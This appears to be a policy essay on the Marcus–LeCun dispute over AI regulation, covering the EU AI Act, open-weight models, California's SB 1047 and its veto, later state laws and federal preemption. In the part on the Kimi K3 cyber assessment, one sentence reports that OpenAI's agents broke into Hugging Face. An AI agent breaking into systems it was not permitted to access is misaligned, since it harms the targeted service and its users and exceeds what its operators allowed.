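In November 2023 the dispute reached the final talks on the EU's AI Act. France, Germany and Italy wanted the makers of general-purpose models to follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. *AI 38 Let's Make a Deal*, a newsletter from that month, described the Act as "on verge of collapse or worse". Marcus was urging his readers to lobby European governments, and had argued since June that companies were unlikely to write good rules for themselves. LeCun's principle of regulating products but not research favoured keeping the models themselves out of the Act. He had told the Senate in September that European start-ups and industry were united against the draft.

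The EU's negotiators agreed on a compromise in December. The Act has binding rules for general-purpose models, but it excuses developers who publish their weights under a free and open licence from some of the paperwork, including the technical documentation others must keep for regulators. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of those models must assess and reduce serious dangers whether or not they publish the weights. The Act does not require approval before release, which Marcus wanted, and it covers models as well as products, though LeCun wanted a law that covered only products.

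### Open models in 2026

Open models did decline in the United States, but no law caused the decline. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would be more careful about which models it opened. Chinese companies took the lead in open models. Lambert (2026) writes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that until mid-October 2026 more than twenty Chinese open models were better than the best Western one. Then Meta published Muse Spark Open and the American start-up Reflection announced its Beam model, which together cut the gap between the best American and Chinese open models roughly in half.

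LeCun was right that companies would want to build on open models and that several developers would supply them. His prediction that openness would keep the United States ahead has proved less accurate. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model in January 2025, he wrote that people should see it as open models overtaking closed ones, not as China overtaking America. He added that DeepSeek had built on open work, including Llama. That is an argument for openness, but it also confirms Warner's fear that foreign rivals would benefit from what American companies published. LeCun could fairly reply that America lost its lead in open models after its own companies became reluctant to release them.

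Events have given more support to his argument about control. In June 2026 the US government blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's closed models Fable and Mythos 5. *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (Kitson, 2026) reports that LeCun compared this to banning the printing press. A government can cut off access to a closed model, but not to weights that people abroad have already downloaded. A country that relies on American AI now has a practical reason to prefer open models, even Chinese ones.

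LeCun's charge of capture has less support. Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, reports that LeCun wrote in November that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had always exaggerated the dangers "so that open models would be made illegal". Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight*, reports that Amodei had published Anthropic's position in July, opposing a ban and asking for mandatory safety testing. Such testing might still burden open developers more than Anthropic. But LeCun was replying to a video in which Amodei told Congress that nobody can take back published weights, which is true whatever Amodei's motives are.

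The best official evidence on misuse concerns hacking. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a complete working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

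Kimi K3, the open model, added little to what closed models could already do. But the developers of the stronger closed models can watch for hacking and ban the people who try it, so a weaker model that nobody supervises may be more useful to a criminal. The two institutes measured Kimi K3's abilities but not how often people misused it, so its marginal risk is uncertain. Closed models do not guarantee safety either, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that same month.

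Moonshot has since adopted something close to a marginal-risk rule. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that in October, before the planned release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company removed hacking-related material from the model's training, saying it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It also argued that open models help more organisations find vulnerabilities in their own software. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp* that Amodei disputes that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

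Moonshot's decision supports LeCun's hope that developers would build in precautions as their models improved, although China had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools a week earlier. It also fits Marcus's 2023 complaint, because a single company again decided how much risk everyone else should accept. This time the company was in Beijing, where an American licensing agency would have had no authority.

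## SB 1047 and the laws that followed it

In 2024 California's legislature tried to make the developers of the largest models, open or closed, legally responsible for preventing disasters. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February, and the Senate passed an early version in May by 32 votes to 1. Marcus supported the bill and LeCun opposed it.

### What the final bill required

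The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", defined as those that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, using computing power that cost more than $100 million at market prices. Fine-tuning a covered model created a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the operation counts every year. The dollar amounts would have risen with inflation, and otherwise only a new law could have changed them.

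The bill required developers to guard against "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime, and other disasters of comparable severity. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which made it a rough test of marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond existing sources.

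Under SB 1047, before training a covered model, the developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how the developer would test for danger. Before release, the developer had to run the tests, record them in enough detail for others to repeat, and put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. It also had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report any safety incident to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. The bill protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers from retaliation for warning the state of dangers.

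The bill would have held developers to the ordinary legal duty of reasonable care, which means taking sensible precautions. To judge whether a developer had met that duty, a court would have considered how good its safety protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers. The Attorney General could have sought damages and an injunction. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to the public, the Attorney General could also have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30% for later violations.

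SB 1047 let developers release a model without an official's approval. The developer made its own assessment and could send the state its first statement of compliance up to 30 days after the model came out. This was much milder than the FDA-like review that Marcus had proposed to the Senate.

### The amendments and the veto

Wiener weakened the bill on 15 August 2024 after criticism from the industry. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) reports that Anthropic had asked him to stop the state from enforcing the rules before any harm occurred and to rely on deterrence instead. In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, Marcus wrote that the changes "broke my heart" and quoted the technology ethicist Carissa Véliz's list of what had been lost. The Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before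 a catastrophe, and companies no longer had to certify their testing under penalty of perjury. The bill no longer created a new state agency. Developers had to take "reasonable care" instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe.

Marcus concluded that the state could use the bill only "after something really bad happens". That is an overstatement, at least for the final text, which also let the Attorney General act against an imminent threat and ask a court for an injunction. But it is hard to prove that a model poses an imminent threat before anyone has been hurt, and Marcus was right that the amendments had moved the bill from preventing disasters towards punishing them.

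The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate passed it the next day by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) gives two main reasons. Newsom thought the bill would make the public feel falsely secure because it left out smaller, specialised models that might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used that system in a high-risk setting.

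Newsom's first reason is an argument for regulating more models, which LeCun did not want, while the second is close to LeCun's principle of regulating applications. Newsom also rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He had been more willing to regulate uses, and in the month before the veto he signed 17 bills on generative AI, including measures against deepfakes, according to the California Governor's Office (2024).

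### LeCun's objections

In June 2024 LeCun asked whether SB 1047 would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry". In July Fortune (2024) listed him among the bill's opponents, who complained that its language was vague. By mid-August, in a passage Lovely quotes, he had argued that without open-source AI, universities could no longer study large models and new companies would have nothing to build on. Meta would survive, he wrote, but "AI start-ups will just die".

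He assumed that the bill would make it legally risky to publish a powerful model's weights, and that large companies would therefore keep theirs private. Start-ups and universities cannot afford to train such models themselves, so they would have nothing to build on.

LeCun made his other well-known remark around 11 September, when the bill was on Newsom's desk. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies had written to Newsom in support of it, warning that powerful models could bring severe risks such as wider access to biological weapons. Hinton had endorsed their letter. VentureBeat reported that LeCun responded the next day by accusing many supporters of a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do, which he blamed on their inexperience, naivety and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead".

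The word "employer" shows that he had people at AI laboratories in mind. The description does not fit Marcus, who worked for no AI laboratory and had told the Senate that AGI might be fifty years away. Marcus still backed SB 1047 because none of the critical harms it covered required AGI; a criminal might use a quite limited model to attack a power grid, for example.

One reader, commenting under Marcus's essay, opposed the bill out of scepticism about language models. The reader thought the models were fluent but incompetent, and that California would be endorsing the industry's hype by regulating them as potential weapons. This is a better objection than LeCun's, because people who share Marcus's doubts could accept it. But a developer whose model was harmless would have had little trouble passing the bill's tests, and would mainly have had to pay for the paperwork.

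The employees' view of the near future now looks less distorted than LeCun's, at least on hacking. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the abilities of Mythos, the model Anthropic announced in April 2026, unprecedented and writes that the Trump administration's attitude to AI risk has shifted markedly since that announcement.

### Marcus's defence of a bill he thought too weak

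Marcus defended the bill in an open letter to Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had attacked it in Fortune. He wrote that the bill covered only specific, severe harms and did not require developers to predict every use of their models. Most of its duties applied only to training runs of $100 million or more, and Marcus said companies that could afford those were "not exactly 'little-tech'". Li had written that the shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", would devastate open-source developers. Marcus replied that, as he understood the latest version, the requirement no longer applied once a model had left its developer's control. He also complained that she offered no concrete alternative.

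In his August essay, Marcus expected the bill to work mainly as a deterrent. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, had told him that developers probably already owed a duty of reasonable care, and that SB 1047 would mostly make them aware of it. If Ramakrishnan was right, the bill would have achieved less than its supporters hoped, but also added less to the legal risk of an open release than LeCun feared.

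Marcus feared that companies worth billions might "make mincemeat" of the bill's reasonable-care standard. He also thought the bill was too narrow. Most of the harms he had described to the Senate, such as defamation and political persuasion, did not count as critical harms under it. He wanted federal legislation as well, and warned that "a messy state-by-state patchwork" could hold AI back. But he thought that if SB 1047 failed, people would conclude that the technology companies always win, and later attempts at regulation would suffer.

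### Four developers under the bill

SB 1047 would have placed no duties on a start-up that trained its own model for $20 million, because the bill's threshold for training was $100 million. A firm that spent $3 million fine-tuning an open covered model would also have been exempt, because the threshold for fine-tuning was $10 million.

A third firm spends $12 million fine-tuning the same model. That passes the cost threshold, but the bill's requirements apply only if the firm also uses at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and it probably has not. If 10²⁶ operations cost about $100 million, as the bill's main thresholds suggest, then $12 million buys about 1.2 × 10²⁵. Computing would have to become two and a half times cheaper before this firm needed its own protocol, tests, audits and compliance statements.

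The company that trained and published the original model has all of these duties from the start. Marcus was right that it need not be able to shut down copies on other people's computers. But it must also take reasonable care that "covered model derivatives", which include the third firm's version, do not cause or materially enable a critical harm. Before releasing the model, it must test for the effects of changes others might make to it.

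It is unclear how the bill would have treated the $3 million version. Read literally, the bill counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would exclude the cheap fine-tuning that strips a model of its safeguards. The legislature almost certainly did not intend that. A court might still have decided that the original release had materially enabled the harm, since unmodified copies also count as derivatives.

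The example shows that critics were wrong to say SB 1047 would burden start-ups directly. Lovely reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz pressed that claim hardest, and Marcus answers it well in his letter to Li. LeCun expected start-ups to suffer indirectly, because Meta and companies like it would stop publishing models. The exemption for start-ups does not address that concern.

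His argument had some merit. A company cannot take back published weights, so it would have had to judge in advance what others might do with them, and a cautious legal department might have chosen not to publish. But the bill required reasonable care, not certainty, and it exempted harm from information already available elsewhere. If a company withheld a model because tests showed that a fine-tuned copy could help someone cause mass casualties, the law would have been working as intended. The main drawback would have been companies withholding safe models because they could not be sure how a court would judge them.

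The bill would not have had that effect at once, because the open models of 2024 were too small to be covered. The largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released that July, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so this model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is less than two-fifths of SB 1047's threshold, though well above the 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Start-ups could have kept fine-tuning Llama 3.1 whether or not Newsom signed the bill. The bill might have affected Meta's later, larger models, but in 2025 Meta became more reluctant to release those openly even without such a law.

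### State laws after the veto

Newsom appointed a group of experts to advise him on AI safeguards. One of its leaders was Li, whom Marcus had challenged to suggest an alternative. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. The Hill describes it as the successor to SB 1047 and calls the earlier bill "much stricter". SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. It also protects whistleblowers and set up a system for companies and the public to report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Governor's Office (2025).

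Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for judging models by the computing power they used, yet SB 53 also sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It adds a test of company size. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers with revenue below $500 million need only produce a simpler transparency report. The legislature cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, similarly requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, as SB 1047 would have. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same core requirement, a published safety framework, in bills from Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts.

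SB 53 differs from SB 1047 most on liability. A company can violate SB 53 by failing to publish or report required information, misleading the public, or ignoring its own framework, but not simply by releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Its requirements are close to the transparency that LeCun told the Senate Meta would welcome, although SB 53 applies to models and he wanted rules for products.

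SB 1047's audit requirement took longer to return. Illinois came closest to it in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law requiring major developers to undergo independent audits every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). California followed on 9 September with two laws that regulate auditors but do not require AI developers in general to hire them. SB 813 lets the state approve independent organisations to assess AI systems, under a framework that Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits that companies need to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).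 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported both California laws.

Newsom's office called the two laws the first of their kind in the nation, but WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with such a system, after Connecticut and Virginia. According to the firm, SB 1119, which Newsom signed a day later, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to minors to have independent child-safety audits, and it lets children who suffer actual harm sue. The law deals more directly than SB 1047 would have with the dangers to teenagers that Marcus had described to the Senate. It also follows LeCun's principle, because it regulates a particular use of AI.

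Marcus had predicted that no major technology company would leave California if SB 1047 passed. Lovely pointed out that leaving would have achieved little, because the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta still have their headquarters there under SB 53. Open releases have also continued, and Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026, ten months after SB 53 took effect. This is only weak evidence against LeCun, because he feared that companies would be held responsible for what others did with their models, and SB 53 does not hold them responsible for that.

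### Federal attempts to override the states

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI by adding a clause to a budget bill. The clause, quoted in the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, would have barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" for ten years. The attempt failed, and by November House leaders were considering another through the annual defence bill, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank.

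President Trump then acted without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that an executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the pressure may have influenced Colorado. The state replaced its broad AI law with a milder one in May 2026, after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued but before any court ruled.

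Congress has since considered replacing state AI safety rules with federal ones. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that the draft's rules for the most advanced models closely followed those of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its effect on state laws.

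Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the state laws that followed SB 1047. In November Trahan proposed that federal law set only a minimum, so that states could keep stronger rules. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which improves her proposal's chances, but Congress has not yet passed any of these bills.

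Marcus's worry about a patchwork of state laws is also the usual argument for overriding them. But he wanted federal law because he thought SB 1047 did too little, so a federal minimum fits his position much better than a freeze on state laws with no federal rules to replace them. A federal minimum would not remove the patchwork, since developers would still have to follow stricter state laws, and someone would have to decide which laws counted as stricter.
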